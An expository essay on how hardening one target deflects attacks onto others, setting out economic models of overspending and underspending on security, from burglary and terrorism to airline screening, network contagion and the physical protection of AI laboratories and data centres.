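# When Protecting One Target Moves Attacks to Another: Deflection and Overspending on Security

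## What one defender's protection does to the others

Protecting one target from attack can make an attack on another more likely. Suppose two neighboring warehouses hold similar goods and have equally poor locks, and the owner of one puts up a fence. A burglar still wants the goods but now has a reason to prefer the warehouse without the fence. Its owner faces a higher chance of a break-in although nothing about her building has changed. If she puts up a fence too, the burglar again chooses between two similar buildings, and the owners benefit only from the extra trouble the fences give him.

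The economists Keohane and Zeckhauser (2003), in *The Ecology of Terror Defense*, used the example of Citigroup Center, a New York skyscraper then undergoing structural reinforcement. Because anyone could observe the work, they expected it to lower both the chance of an attack on the building and the damage from one. If it also made an attack on the Chrysler Building or the Sears Tower in Chicago more likely, the total gain might be much smaller than the gain to Citigroup Center's owners and occupants. They offered this as an illustration and had no evidence that any terrorist had changed his plans.

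The idea has a longer history in the study of ordinary crime. *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, by the criminologist Barnes, traces the word "displacement" to a 1976 article by Reppetto, who never fully defined it. In 1978 the economist Clotfelter asked whether one victim's incentives to reduce crime match those of victims as a group. Shavell's *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (1991) built a more detailed model of the same problem. Shavell had a practical reason to study private choices, since a 1984 count he cites put private spending on security at $21.7 billion and public spending at $13.8 billion. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Lakdawalla and Zanjani's *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (2002) used similar reasoning to explain why governments might subsidise insurance against terrorism.

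### Terms

Hardening is spending that makes an attack on a target harder, costlier or less likely to succeed, such as spending on fences, guards, reinforced columns or network security. When hardening prevents an attack at one target, the result is deflection if the attack reappears at another target and deterrence if it does not reappear anywhere. Shavell calls deflection "diversion", and criminologists mostly call it "displacement". Keohane and Zeckhauser use "diversion" for a shift onto other people at the same target and "displacement" for a shift to a different target.

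Deflection is harder to distinguish from deterrence than the definitions suggest. If a burglar gives up on one house and breaks into another a month later, it is unclear whether the first house's alarm moved that burglary. In one study of burglars that Barnes describes, an offender counted as displaced only if he would normally have committed another offence the same day. At the other extreme, some writers hold that any offender who does not give up crime has been displaced. Alarms and better safes made bank burglary so difficult that young criminals may rob convenience stores without ever considering it, and Barnes thinks one could fairly call that displacement too, across a generation. The most useful test is to call an attack deflected if it would not have happened at the second target had the first stayed as it was.

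An external effect is a gain or loss that one defender's choice causes to others and that the defender does not count, such as the higher risk at the unfenced warehouse. A set of choices is an equilibrium if no party can gain by changing only its own choice. The joint optimum is the level of protection that minimises the defenders' combined losses and costs. Overspending is protection above the joint optimum, even if it lowers total risk.

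The equilibrium may differ from the joint optimum. In one of Shavell's examples, a householder who puts iron bars on his windows may be almost certain to send a thief elsewhere, but bars on every house might cut the probability of theft only by half. Each householder decides whether to install bars based on a larger reduction in risk than the street would get if everyone installed them.

The joint optimum counts only the defenders' gains and losses, leaving out everyone else, including attackers. Shavell treats this as a real choice, because theft transfers goods from one person to another and destroys nothing by itself. In his analysis, society loses the resources spent on precautions and the effort thieves put in, so victims acting as a group would buy more protection than is best for society. The choice is easier for sabotage, because nobody gains a working machine when one is wrecked,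 and few people would count the saboteur's satisfaction as a benefit.

### The accounting

A little arithmetic shows when a defender's interest and the group's interest come apart. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Protection costs its buyer *c* and spares the buyer an expected loss *b*, the probability of an attack times the damage, before and after. It causes harm of *D* × *b* elsewhere, where *D* is the deflection ratio: the harm that moved attacks cause at other targets, per unit of harm avoided at the hardened one. It also spares others *S* × *b*, where *S* is the protective spillover: the harm avoided at other targets, again per unit of harm avoided at the hardened one. Then:

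Private gain = *b* − *c*

Joint gain = (1 − *D* + *S*)*b* − *c*

Keohane and Zeckhauser describe two ordinary ways for *S* to be large. In a "discouragement effect", precautions make a whole target less attractive. For example, if families store their own antibiotics, an anthrax attack on their city would harm fewer people. In a "containment effect", which they take from work by Kunreuther and Heal, an airline that screens its bags also protects the other airlines that would have received them. One act can increase both *S* and *D*. When people leave a threatened city, they make it a less attractive target, which protects those who remain but may raise the danger in the next city.

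Suppose a fence has *b* = 10, *c* = 4, *D* = 0.8 and *S* = 0. The buyer avoids a loss of 10 and pays 4, a net gain of 6. The attacks that move to the neighbours cause them losses of 8. Total harm falls from 10 to 8, but the group has paid 4 for that reduction of 2, so it is 2 worse off. Overspending can therefore occur even when protection lowers the total risk.

Now give the neighbour the same choice, and suppose the effects add up. Each owner gains 6 from their own fence and loses 8 from the other's, so with two fences each is 2 worse off than with none. Neither will take a fence down alone, because that would cost the owner 6. Two fences are therefore the equilibrium and no fences the joint optimum. (In practice the effects may not add up so neatly, since a burglar who meets two fences has no softer building to turn to.)

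Different numbers can produce the opposite failure, too little protection. Suppose *b* = 10, *c* = 12, *D* = 0.2 and *S* = 0.6. The buyer would pay 12 to avoid a loss of 10, losing 2, and so does not buy. The purchase would also have caused harm of 2 elsewhere and prevented 6, so the group would have gained 2. If both neighbours bought, each would lose 2 on their own protection and gain 4 from the other's, so both are worse off when neither buys.

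When *D* equals *S*, the private gain and the joint gain are the same, so a selfish buyer makes the right choice for the group at any price. Overspending in this sense requires *D* to be larger than *S*, and too little protection requires *S* to be larger than *D*, but whether either happens also depends on the price. If the first fence had cost 1 instead of 4, the group would have gained 1 from it, even with four-fifths of the harm still landing next door. Protection raises total harm only when *D* exceeds 1 + *S*, and then it leaves the group worse off even if it is free.

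### Moved attacks and the people they hit

*D* is the share of prevented attacks that reappear elsewhere, multiplied by the harm a moved attack does in its new place relative to the harm it would have done in the old one. A *D* of 0.8 may mean that four in five prevented attacks move and do equal damage, or that two in five move and do twice the damage. A defender who hears that "most attacks do not move" learns about the share but not about the relative harm.

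The share can fall below one because switching targets has disadvantages for the attacker. Barnes uses the criminologist Eck's idea of "familiarity decay": the less an offender knows about the alternative, the less likely he is to take it up. The relative harm of the displaced attack depends on what the attacker wanted. An attacker who chose the first target because it offered the greatest possible damage can only move to a less damaging one. But Keohane and Zeckhauser mention terrorists who instead want fear, publicity or spectacular pictures, and their second choice could be deadlier.

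The split is exact only when all of *b* comes from prevented attacks. Some protection reduces the damage from each attack without changing the number of attacks. Shavell's example is a safe that a thief cannot see until he is inside the house. The part of *b* that comes from such protection diverts no attackers to other targets, and it lowers *D*.

Protection can benefit the group even if every prevented attack moves to another target, because relative harm can be small. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls displacement "benign" when the displaced crime does less harm, and Barnes, following Barr and Pease, adds the case in which crime leaves heavily victimised areas and spreads more evenly. If every prevented attack reappears but does three-tenths of the damage, *D* is 0.3, and the first fence (*b* = 10, *c* = 4) now yields a joint gain of 3.

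The neighbours have still lost 3 because of a fence they did not choose, so "benign" is an odd word for its effect on them. The buyer, who is 6 ahead, could pay them the full 3 and keep 3, which would mostly answer the objection. Without a payment, the outcome can be unfair even though the total is lower, and there is some reason to expect the losers to be people who had less to begin with. Decreuse, Mongrain and Ypersele (2022), in *Property crime and private protection allocation within cities*, model households in rich neighbourhoods as likelier to enter a race for protection, which drives criminals toward poorer areas. Their calibrated model reproduces the Canadian pattern of victimisation and protection by income.

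Public protection raises the same problem. *Stirring Up a Hornets' Nest* (Galiani, Lopez Cruz and Torrens, 2016) models a city that can concentrate its police in some neighbourhoods or spread them evenly. When police are concentrated, the rich pay high housing prices for safe streets and the poor live with the crime. If wage inequality is high, concentration can still produce higher total welfare, although unskilled residents as a group do better when police are spread evenly. The economists propose taxes and transfers to compensate the people left unprotected. Measuring losses in money also makes a burglary in a poor household look small, so harm that appears relatively low may partly reflect how little the victims own.

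A single defender with many sites bears the losses at every site and so takes all of them into account. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2007) studies a defender who divides resources among several locations and an attacker who sees the division before picking one to attack. Protecting one location more makes an attack on the others likelier, and the defender uses this to steer the attacker, sometimes by leaving a location undefended on purpose. This may be the best policy for the defender's total losses, but the people who work at the undefended location bear more of the risk and might want a say in the decision.

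### When the targets are AI laboratories

Defenders are harder to identify when the targets are AI laboratories (the companies and institutes that build the most capable AI systems) and the data centres that house their computers, because several defenders can share responsibility for one building. The laboratory decides whom to hire, how to guard its networks and whether to keep copies of its work at another site. The data-centre operator, which may be a different company, pays for walls, guards and spare power. The host country, where the data centre stands, supplies police and, if it has them, air defences. In an attack, the laboratory loses months of work, the operator loses equipment, and the host country may lose lives and future investment. Possible attackers include a hostile state, an armed group acting for it or for itself, and criminals who want a ransom. The danger considered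 here is sabotage, meaning deliberate disruption of a project or facility by an outside party, rather than theft of its secrets. Protecting one target may move the attack to a rival laboratory, a smaller project or another host country. A laboratory with sites in several countries will take into account an attack that moves between its own sites, but it has no such reason to consider one that moves to a competitor, whose delay it may even welcome.

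### Where the views part

Whether a hardening measure resembles the first fence or the second depends on *D* and *S*, and disagreements about them come down to three questions.

Lakdawalla and Zanjani mostly assume that attackers have fixed resources, so whatever they stop using against a hardened target goes to the others. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that research on policing has consistently found that displacement is the exception, and that benefits spread to other places at least as often. The Center wrote it partly to help police answer their critics, and Barnes warns that most such studies were too small to detect displacement even if it had occurred. Findings about burglars may also not apply to saboteurs.

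Spending on protection may hurt or help the neighbours, depending on whether a thief can see the protection. Bars on a window give him a reason to pick another house, while a hidden safe does not. In *Individual Protection Against Property Crime*, van Ypersele and Hotte conclude that observable protection always has a negative effect on others, whereas unobservable protection deters crime generally.

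A breach at one target can spread to others. If one airline fails to screen a bag, for example, a bomb in it can end up on another airline's plane. Where targets depend on each other in this way, protecting one also protects the rest, and *S* can exceed *D* even though some attacks move to other targets.

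## The case that hardening moves attacks and wastes money

The case against hardening is simplest when an attacker is certain to strike somebody. Protection then only changes who the victim is. Every attack that one defender avoids falls on another and does the same damage, so the deflection ratio *D* is 1, the protective spillover *S* is 0, and the group wastes everything it spends on protection.

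### A contest over who takes the attack

The contest below is an original illustration and does not come from the published models that follow it. Two defenders face one attack, which is certain to come and certain to succeed, and which will cost its victim 100. If defender *i* spends *x_i* and defender *j* spends *x_j*, the attack falls on *i* with probability

*x_j* / (*x_i* + *x_j*)

A defender who spends three times as much as the other therefore has one chance in four of being the victim. If neither spends anything, a coin toss decides. Defender *i*'s expected cost is the risk times the loss, plus the spending:

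100 × *x_j* / (*x_i* + *x_j*) + *x_i*

Suppose one defender spends 1. The other's best reply is to spend 9, which cuts its risk to 10% and its expected cost to 19. The first defender then faces a 90% risk, and its best reply is to spend 21. The best reply to 21 is about 24.8, and spending settles at 25 each, where one more unit of protection would save a defender one unit of expected loss. Each still faces a 50% risk, as it did when nobody spent anything, but its expected cost has risen from 50 to 75.

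Neither defender can get out of this alone, because one that stopped spending while the other continued would certainly be attacked and lose 100.

Suppose one attack will cause a loss of 100 to one of *n* defenders, and each defender's chance of being hit is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is what it spends on protection. In equilibrium, each spends 100(*n* − 1)/*n*². Ten defenders spend 9 each, or 90 in total, and each still has a one-in-ten chance of being hit. Each has an expected cost of 19, compared with 10 if nobody had bought protection. As the group grows, each member spends less, but the total spent on shifting the attack to others approaches the 100 lost in the attack itself.

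The waste also depends on how sharply the attacker responds to differences in protection. If the odds depend on the square of what each defender spends, two defenders spend 50 each. Each then has an expected total cost of 100, the same as if it spent nothing and were certain to be hit.

### Attackers who spread their effort

Lakdawalla and Zanjani model attackers as a "syndicate" of terrorists, criminals or soldiers that divides a fixed budget among several targets. The chance of a successful attack on a target rises with what the syndicate spends there and falls with what the target spends on its own protection. Protection also makes each dollar the syndicate spends on that target less productive.

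The syndicate divides its money among targets so that the last dollar spent on each adds the same chance of success. Hardening one target reduces what the last dollar adds there, so the syndicate moves some of the money it was spending there to the other targets. If those targets are alike, it splits the money equally, so with ten targets, each of the other nine gets a ninth.

Protection does some good in this model, unlike in the contest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fence lowers the chance of a successful attack on its owner by 3 percentage points even if the attackers' effort stays the same, and by another 4 points because they move some of that effort elsewhere. The owner counts all 7 points as a gain, but the total risk to the other targets rises by 4 points, so the group gains only 3.

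Lakdawalla and Zanjani conclude that owners would choose the level of protection that is best for the group if they treated terrorism like an earthquake or a hurricane, whose likelihood does not depend on anyone's precautions. That level is therefore above zero in their model, and owners overspend by the amount they pay to divert attackers to their neighbors.

When one owner's fence raises the risk of attack for neighbors, it may harm them even if they are never attacked. A fully insured neighbor would recover any damage, but the insurer will charge a higher premium because of the added risk.

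The same paper describes another cost that individual defenders ignore. A firm may protect itself by moving out of a prominent downtown building, but national prestige or morale may suffer when many firms do so. Lakdawalla and Zanjani compare this with a soldier whose caution is sensible for him but lowers his side's chance of winning the war. This argument is looser than the one about moved attacks because prestige has no standard unit of measurement, and a government could use it to criticize almost any company that relocates.

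### Attackers who pick the weakest target

A group that can mount only one attack cannot spread its effort across targets. Lakdawalla and Zanjani mention an attacker who hits only the least defended of several identical targets, but they set the case aside because it has no stable equilibrium in which an attack remains possible. If every target had the same protection, any one of them could escape the attack by spending slightly more.

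*Defending Multiple Terrorist Targets* (Lee, 2013) models a version of this problem as a three-step game. A terrorist first learns how costly an operation would be and decides whether to start one. The targets then choose, without knowing his decision, how much to spend on reducing an attack's chance of success. Finally, the terrorist sees how strong each target is and strikes the weakest.

No target can settle on a fixed level of protection. If all of them chose the same level, each could avoid the attack by spending slightly more. If their levels differed, any target stronger than the weakest could save money by cutting its protection to just above the weakest target's. Lee finds that in an equilibrium where all the targets follow the same strategy, each must choose its protection at random from a range. Identical targets then end up with unequal protection, and the attack falls on whichever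 happened to choose least.

The lowest amount in the range is what a target would spend if it knew that any attack would fall on it. The highest equals the weakest target's spending plus its expected loss. A target must do equally well anywhere in the range, or it would stop choosing the worse amounts. So every target has the same expected cost as if it knew it would be the victim of any attack, and it gets no safety from having other targets around it.

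In an invented example, two targets face an operation that is certain to go ahead. A successful attack costs 100, and a target can cut the chance of success to *p* by spending 100(1 − *p*)². A target that knew it would be the victim would choose a *p* of 50%, paying 25 for protection and losing 50 on average, for an expected cost of 75. In equilibrium, each target spends between 25 and 75 and has an expected cost of 75. Their combined expected cost is therefore 150, compared with 100 if neither had any protection. If they agreed on a common level of protection, they could reduce the total to 87.5 by spending 6.25 each.

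Lee's finding that targets protect themselves too much needs a qualification, which Lee supplies. The comparison is with targets that coordinate their spending but cannot commit to it in advance. If they could also commit before the terrorist decides whether to begin, they would choose to spend more than that, because a credible promise of strong defences would persuade some terrorists not to start. Lee's two results do not settle whether targets racing each other spend more or less than targets that could both coordinate and commit. (In the invented example the operation is certain to go ahead, so there is nobody for a commitment to discourage.)

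### Why ten defenders pay 10 to avoid a loss of 4

In *Multidefender Security Games*, Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015) measure the waste with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost at the joint optimum. A value of 1 means selfish defenders do as well as a single planner would.

In their simplest game, each of *n* defenders has one target worth *v*. Guarding it all the time costs *c*, and guarding it part of the time costs proportionally less. The defenders first choose how often to guard their targets. The attacker sees these choices and strikes the least-guarded target, picking at random among ties. The target's owner loses *v* if it is unguarded at the time and nothing otherwise.

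Suppose ten defenders each guard their target half the time, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being the victim. A defender who raises its cover to 51% removes that risk and pays only a hundredth of *c* more. The others can do the same, and the argument also holds when everyone is at 60% or 99%. It fails only when every target is guarded all the time.

When every target is fully protected, a defender who relaxed would become the weakest target, and the attacker would be sure to choose it. For each hour without a guard, the defender would save *c* and lose *v*. If *v* is at least as large as *c*, the defender gains nothing by relaxing, and full protection everywhere is the only equilibrium.

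Suppose there are 10 defenders (*n*), protection costs each of them 1 (*c*), and a successful attack causes a loss of 4 (*v*). In equilibrium the defenders spend 10 in total and suffer no loss. If nobody bought protection, the group would lose only 4, because the attacker can strike only once. The price of anarchy is therefore 10/4, or 2.5. In general it is *nc*/*v* when *v* lies between *c* and *nc*. Each additional defender adds *c* to the group's spending but doesn't increase the damage the attacker can do, so the ratio rises in proportion to the number of defenders, reaching 25 with 100 defenders.

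Under the formula, three defenders with the same costs would pay a total of 3 to prevent a loss of 4, which is the right choice for the group. Overspending begins when guarding every target costs more than one loss.

Defenders can overspend even when a target is worth less than it costs to guard. If the target's value *v* is 0.5 and the cost of guarding *c* is 1, the game has no exact equilibrium, so Lou and colleagues use the closest approximation, the set of choices that leaves each defender with the least to gain by changing. Ten defenders then each guard half the time and bear a total cost of 5.25, although the possible loss is 0.5.

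When the model is extended to owners with several targets, having fewer owners doesn't reduce spending until guarding all of one owner's sites costs more than an attack would. Suppose there are twelve sites, with *c* at 1 and *v* at 4. Twelve separate owners spend 12. Three owners with four sites each also spend 12, because each can still push the attack onto the other two by guarding all its sites a little more. With two owners of six sites each, the nearest thing to an equilibrium has a total cost of about 9.3, more than twice the loss of 4 that a single owner would accept.

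In the simplest game, the owner of a target that nobody attacks loses nothing beyond the money spent on guarding it. Lou and colleagues then drop that assumption and also let attacks do some harm to guarded targets. With these changes, the price of anarchy no longer grows without limit. They regard this version as the normal case and their simpler games as the exception.

In one of their illustrations, a target costs its owner 1 if it is not attacked, 2 if it is attacked with a guard, and 10 if it is attacked without one. A guard costs another 1. Their formulas give ten defenders with one target each a total cost of 21 when choosing separately, compared with 19 at the joint optimum. For a hundred defenders, the totals are 201 and 109. The ratio stays below 2 for any number of defenders.

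The ratio levels off because each new target adds an unavoidable loss of 1 to both totals. The money wasted still grows with the number of defenders, from 2 with ten to 92 with a hundred, and it keeps rising after that.

### Moving the risk and removing it

Overspending can leave the total risk unchanged. In the contest, two defenders spend 50, but the attack still happens and costs 100. Overspending can also remove the risk but cost more than the loss it prevents, as when ten defenders pay 10 to avoid a loss of 4.

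Suppose the ten defenders hire guards one at a time. The first guard moves the attack to the other nine defenders, the second moves it to the remaining eight, and so on, until nine have guards and the attack is certain to hit the tenth. By then the group has spent 9 and will still lose 4. Only the tenth guard prevents the loss, and at a price of 1 it is well worth it for its owner. The first nine guards don't benefit the group unless all ten defenders hire one.

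Someone who judges a security programme by the number of successful attacks could easily miss that it costs too much. If spending only moves attacks, the total across all targets stays the same, and anyone who looks beyond the protected sites can see the waste. But if spending prevents attacks at too high a cost, the total falls and the programme looks successful. To find the waste, an evaluator would have to compare the cost with an estimate of the losses prevented, and a security department has little reason to keep that estimate modest.

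Cutting back is also harder when the spending has removed the risk. In the contest, any equal reduction by both defenders leaves them better off. In the game with ten guards, if one defender gives up its guard, the group pays 9 for the rest and loses 4, for a total of 13 instead of 10. With *m* guards left, the total is *m* + 4, so the group saves money only if five or fewer remain.

### When governments pay for the protection

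Governments can get into the same race with each other. In *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, the economist Sandler (2003) calls this a "deterrence race". He uses "deterrence" for defensive measures that may only deflect an attack, so he is mostly describing races to harden targets.

His example has two countries that face the same terrorists. Stronger defences bring a gain of 6 to the country that adopts them and a loss of 4 to each country. The adopting country's loss covers the expense and the risk that a deflected attack will harm it abroad, while the other country's is the damage from attacks diverted to its soil. A country that acts alone has a net gain of 2, and the other loses 4. If both act, each gains 6 and loses 4 twice, so each is 2 worse off than if neither had acted. Yet each country is better off by 2 if it acts, whatever the other does, so both act.

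Sandler adds that overspending grows with the number of countries. If each country's defences imposed a loss of 4 on every other country, five countries that all strengthened their defences would each lose 14. That probably overstates the loss, because a deflected attack can hit only one of the other four countries, and the loss to each should fall as the group grows.

Partial cooperation can make the race worse. Countries that share intelligence but set their defences separately learn which of them the terrorists would most like to attack, and that country can then work harder to push the attack elsewhere. Sandler also finds that governments can spend too much on guarding themselves while spending too little on striking the terrorists. One country pays for a strike and all of them benefit, so each waits for another to do it.

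Keohane and Zeckhauser describe another way public protection can achieve nothing, which they compare with traffic congestion. When a city adds a lane to a crowded road, more people drive until the road is as slow as the alternatives. In their model, people choose between a place that terrorists may attack and a safe but less convenient one. The more people in the dangerous place, the more attractive it is to attackers. People leave until the expected harm from staying equals the inconvenience of leaving.

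Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person who leaves loses 10, each person present during an attack loses 100, and the probability of an attack is 20% times the share of people who stay. Half the people stay, so the probability of an attack is 10%. Those who stay expect to lose 10 from an attack, and those who leave lose 10 from the inconvenience of avoiding it.

Suppose the government improves security so that the probability of an attack is 12.5% times the share of people who stay. People come back until four-fifths of them are in the dangerous place, which returns the probability to 10%. Everyone again expects to lose 10, so the spending has helped no one. People would gain only if security pushed the probability below 10% with everyone present.

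Keohane and Zeckhauser argue that too few individuals leave, because nobody counts the protection that leaving gives to those who remain. With the original numbers, total losses would be lowest if only a quarter stayed. Their argument supports the case against hardening only by showing how a government can make a place harder to attack and leave the public no better off, not by showing that individuals overspend on their own safety.

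The result is exact only when everyone finds leaving equally inconvenient. If some people mind leaving more than others, part of the benefit remains. Keohane and Zeckhauser also note that when protection at one place sends attackers to another, people can leave the second place too, so its residents lose less than they would if they had to stay.

### What the argument depends on

The results of all these models depend on hardening shifting much of the danger to other targets, and that requires assumptions about attackers and targets that may not hold.

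The contest assumes that the attack will happen whatever the defenders do. Lakdawalla and Zanjani make a similar assumption when they fix the attackers' budget. An extremist group with no political wing may see no alternative to terrorism, and its outside funding may depend far more on the power of its state sponsors, or on an old ethnic or religious conflict, than on how well its targets protect themselves. Lakdawalla and Zanjani admit that protection could make the group poorer by discouraging its funders, which might reduce the danger to everyone. It could also make the group richer if its sponsors took the new guards as a sign that the last attack had worked. The reasons for assuming a fixed budget fit ideological groups better than criminals who want a ransom, since criminals have other ways to make money.

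A modified version of the contest lets the attacker choose not to attack. Each defender's chance of being the victim is now (1/*x_i*) / (1/*x_i* + 1/*x_j* + *g*), where *g* is how attractive not attacking is to the attacker. If neither defender spends anything, the attack is still certain. The figures in the table are again original calculations, and each row uses the value of *g* that produces the outcome in its first column.

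| How often the attacker gives up in equilibrium | Spending by each defender | Expected loss from attacks, both defenders | Total cost | Lowest total cost the two could reach together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 25 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| One time in three | 22.2 | 66.7 | 111.1 | 99.7 |
| Half the time | 18.75 | 50 | 87.5 | 85.0 |

The defenders overspend in every row, but the waste falls from 50 to about 11 and then to 2.5. When the attacker gives up half the time, the defenders are better off overspending than having no protection, which would cost them 100. So evidence that some attacks move does not by itself show that hardening is a serious waste. The amount wasted depends heavily on whether hardening prevents a tenth of the attacks outright or half of them, and that share cannot be determined from the models.

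The race also needs targets of similar value. Suppose one target is worth 10 and nine others are worth 1 each, a full-time guard costs 1, and the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. Guarding the valuable target nine-tenths of the time lowers the expected damage from an attack on it to 1, the same as for any other target. This costs 0.9 and reduces the group's expected loss from 10 to 1. The race starts only when the best target is no more attractive to the attacker than the rest. A critic of hardening would have to show that a target has passed that point, which may be difficult for the most valuable site in a group.

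Some attackers may even prefer a well-defended target. Lakdawalla and Zanjani mention terrorists who would want to destroy one to show what they can do. Each target would then try to have weaker defenses than its neighbors, which Lakdawalla and Zanjani call a "race to the bottom".

The race also depends on the attacker knowing who is better protected. Lee points out that if the terrorist had to pick his target before he knew how strong each one was, no target would gain by outspending the others.

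Finally, the argument holds only if one defender's protection does the others little good. Lakdawalla and Zanjani say in a revised version of their paper that this depends on the nature of the terrorist group. Sandler describes a case where the benefit to others outweighs the harm. A country whose own borders are secure may have most to fear for its citizens abroad, but the host country may suffer little when terrorists attack them and would then have little reason to spend on protecting them.

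Sandler's example is Greece, where the group 17 November attacked American, NATO and other foreign targets. Between 1973 and the first arrests in the summer of 2002, it carried out 146 attacks and murdered 22 people. Sandler notes that the arrests followed an accidental explosion rather than clever police work. The benefits to others can also come from links between targets. When Lou and colleagues let damage spread easily from one target to the next, they found that defenders mostly protected themselves too little.

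## The case that targets protect themselves too little

*Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) notes that economists who studied network security long expected people to spend too little on it. A breach at one target can spread to others, so a careless owner bears only part of the loss. Hardening targets can also make attacks less profitable. Some attackers then stop, which helps every target they might have struck, including those that spent nothing. In either case, the protective spillover *S* may exceed the deflection ratio *D*, and a selfish buyer then spends less than the joint optimum.

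### A bag from another airline

The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 reached Pan Am in a bag transferred from another airline. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this kind of danger with two airlines that each decide whether to screen the bags their own passengers check in. Screening costs *c* and removes the risk from those bags. An airline that does not screen has a probability *p* of taking a bomb aboard from its own passengers, and a probability *q* of passing one to the other airline. A bomb causes the airline a loss of *L*. A second bomb adds no further loss, because the first has already ruined the airline.

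If the other airline screens, an airline's only remaining danger is from its own bags. Screening them saves it *pL*, so it screens if *c* is less than *pL*.

Now suppose the other airline does not screen. An airline that screens pays *c* and still expects to lose *qL* to transferred bags. An airline that does not screen expects to lose *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*, where the factor (1 − *p*) is there because a transferred bomb matters only if no bomb has already come from the airline's own passengers. Apart from its price, screening therefore saves

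*pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* − *qL* = *pL*(1 − *q*)

This is less than *pL*, because some of the time a transferred bomb would have ruined the airline anyway. An airline therefore screens only if the other does when

*pL*(1 − *q*) < *c* < *pL*

In their numerical example, *p* is 10%, *q* is 20%, *L* is 1,000 and *c* is 95. Screening is worth 100 to an airline if the other screens and 80 if the other does not. The table gives an airline's expected cost in each case.

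| | Other airline screens | Other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 95 | 295 |
| This airline does not screen | 100 | 280 |

An airline gains nothing by stopping if both screen, or by starting if neither does, because starting alone would raise its cost from 280 to 295. Both situations are therefore equilibria, but the one without screening costs almost three times as much. Here the airlines need only assurance, because each will screen once it is confident that the other will.

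If screening costs 150, even assurance that the other airline will screen is not enough. An airline saves at most 100 by screening, so it never does, although if both screened, each would pay 150 instead of losing 280. When one airline already screens, the second would save itself 100 and the first airline 200 by screening too, so *S* is 2. The second airline ignores the 200 when it decides. Insurance did not correct this when Kunreuther and Heal wrote, because an airline's insurer paid for its client's loss no matter which airline had accepted the bag.

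The example depends on a high value of *q*. Kunreuther and Heal introduce *q* as the chance that a dangerous bag accepted by one airline is transferred to the other. By that definition, a bomb arrives from an unscreened airline with probability *pq*, or 2%, and screening when the other airline doesn't is worth 98. An airline that could screen for 95 would do so whether or not the other did. The paper's payoffs hold only if *q* is the whole chance that a bomb arrives from the other airline, which makes transferred bags twice as dangerous as the airline's own.

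Adding airlines changes little, because each one receives a smaller share of any other's transfers. With ten airlines and the same probabilities, screening is worth about 82 to an airline when none of the others screens. At a price of 95, an airline gains by screening only when at least seven of the other nine do. A few early movers would therefore not lead the others to screen, but once seven airlines had joined, the other three would screen without any pressure.

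The problem is worse in computer networks, because one compromised machine can infect all the others, while a bag can destroy only one plane. With ten machines and the same probabilities, protecting one machine when the other nine are unprotected is worth only about 13, and this value falls towards zero as the network grows. Fires in apartment buildings are between these two cases. The insurance agent for Heal's building told him that a serious fire usually destroys the floor where it starts and damages two floors above with smoke and flames and two below with water.

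All of this takes *p* as fixed, so a bomb is as likely to enter an unscreened airline when every other airline screens as when none does. If terrorists looked for unscreened airlines, the last one left would be far more dangerous to fly and would have a much stronger reason to screen. Kunreuther and Heal recognise this when they discuss burglary, where an advertised alarm moves the danger to other houses.

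### Attackers who give up

Hardening one target can also protect others that have no link to it, if attackers decide that an attack is no longer worth the effort. In an invented example, 100 people are each considering an attack on one of ten similar targets. Success is worth 100 to each person, and the cost of mounting an attack varies evenly among them from 0 to 100. If attacks succeed 80% of the time, the 80 people whose costs are below 80 go ahead, and 64 succeed.

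If every target hardens so that attacks succeed only 60% of the time, 60 people go ahead and 36 succeed. The chance of success has fallen by 25%, but the number of successful attacks has fallen by 44%, because there are fewer attacks and each is less likely to work.

What one target achieves alone depends on the attackers' knowledge. Suppose they choose a target at random and find out how strong it is only after they have paid for the attack. When one target hardens, the average chance of success falls to 78% and two attackers give up. The hardened target now expects 4.68 successful attacks instead of 6.4, a saving of 1.72. Each of the other nine saves 0.16, or 1.44 between them, so *S* is about 0.84. If a successful attack costs its victim 10 and hardening costs 25, the owner would lose by buying it, since it saves only 17.2. The group would gain, since it saves 31.6. (A hidden tracking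 device in a car is the standard real example of this kind of protection.)

Attackers who can compare the targets first instead all go to the nine unhardened ones, where attacks still succeed 80% of the time, and nobody gives up. The hardened target saves 6.4, but the others between them lose 6.4 more. An attacker gives up only when even his best remaining target is no longer worth attacking, so the number of attackers falls only after all ten targets have hardened. Targets face the same problem with Lee's terrorist, who might not begin if they could commit to strong defences in advance.

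The gain also requires some attackers to be close to giving up already. If everyone in the example had costs below 50, hardening to 60% would discourage no one. Many thieves who weigh the likely takings against the trouble are probably close to giving up, but a group that values the attack at many times its cost is not.

### Attackers who choose and breaches that spread

Some attacks hit whoever is vulnerable, while others are aimed at a chosen victim. *Protecting shared information in networks* (De Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of each. The WannaCry ransomware infected about 200,000 computers in 2017 because their operators had not installed a patch, whereas the 2016 theft of thousands of emails from the Democratic National Committee was a targeted attack.

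Acemoglu and colleagues compare both kinds of attack in one model. Each agent in a network chooses a level of protection, which is the probability that an infection reaching it will fail. The attack starts at one agent and spreads along the network's links through every agent it infects.

When an infection starts at a random point and all agents have similar positions in the network, each agent chooses the jointly optimal level of protection or less. The reason differs from the one in the airline model, where an airline has less reason to screen its own bags when others don't screen theirs, because its screening does nothing about transferred bags. Here protection works against an infection from any direction, so an agent has less reason to protect itself when its neighbours are well protected.

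In a less regular network, some agents are gatekeepers, which an infection must pass through to get from one part of the network to another. When protection is expensive and everyone buys only a little, an agent's spending depends on how well gatekeepers shield it, while its spending at the joint optimum depends on how many others it shields as a gatekeeper. The agents that spend most may therefore not be the ones that should, as happens in one of the paper's examples. Even when overall protection is too low, one agent's neglect can push another to spend more than its own share of the joint optimum.

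In the other half of the model, the attacker sees every agent's protection and tries to infect as many agents as possible, although precise aim costs him more. An agent's protection shields its neighbours from infection but also makes the attacker more likely to target them. In a two-agent example, the agents overspend slightly, each choosing a protection level of 66% when the joint optimum is 63%. With the cost function used, their combined losses and spending are less than 1% above the minimum.

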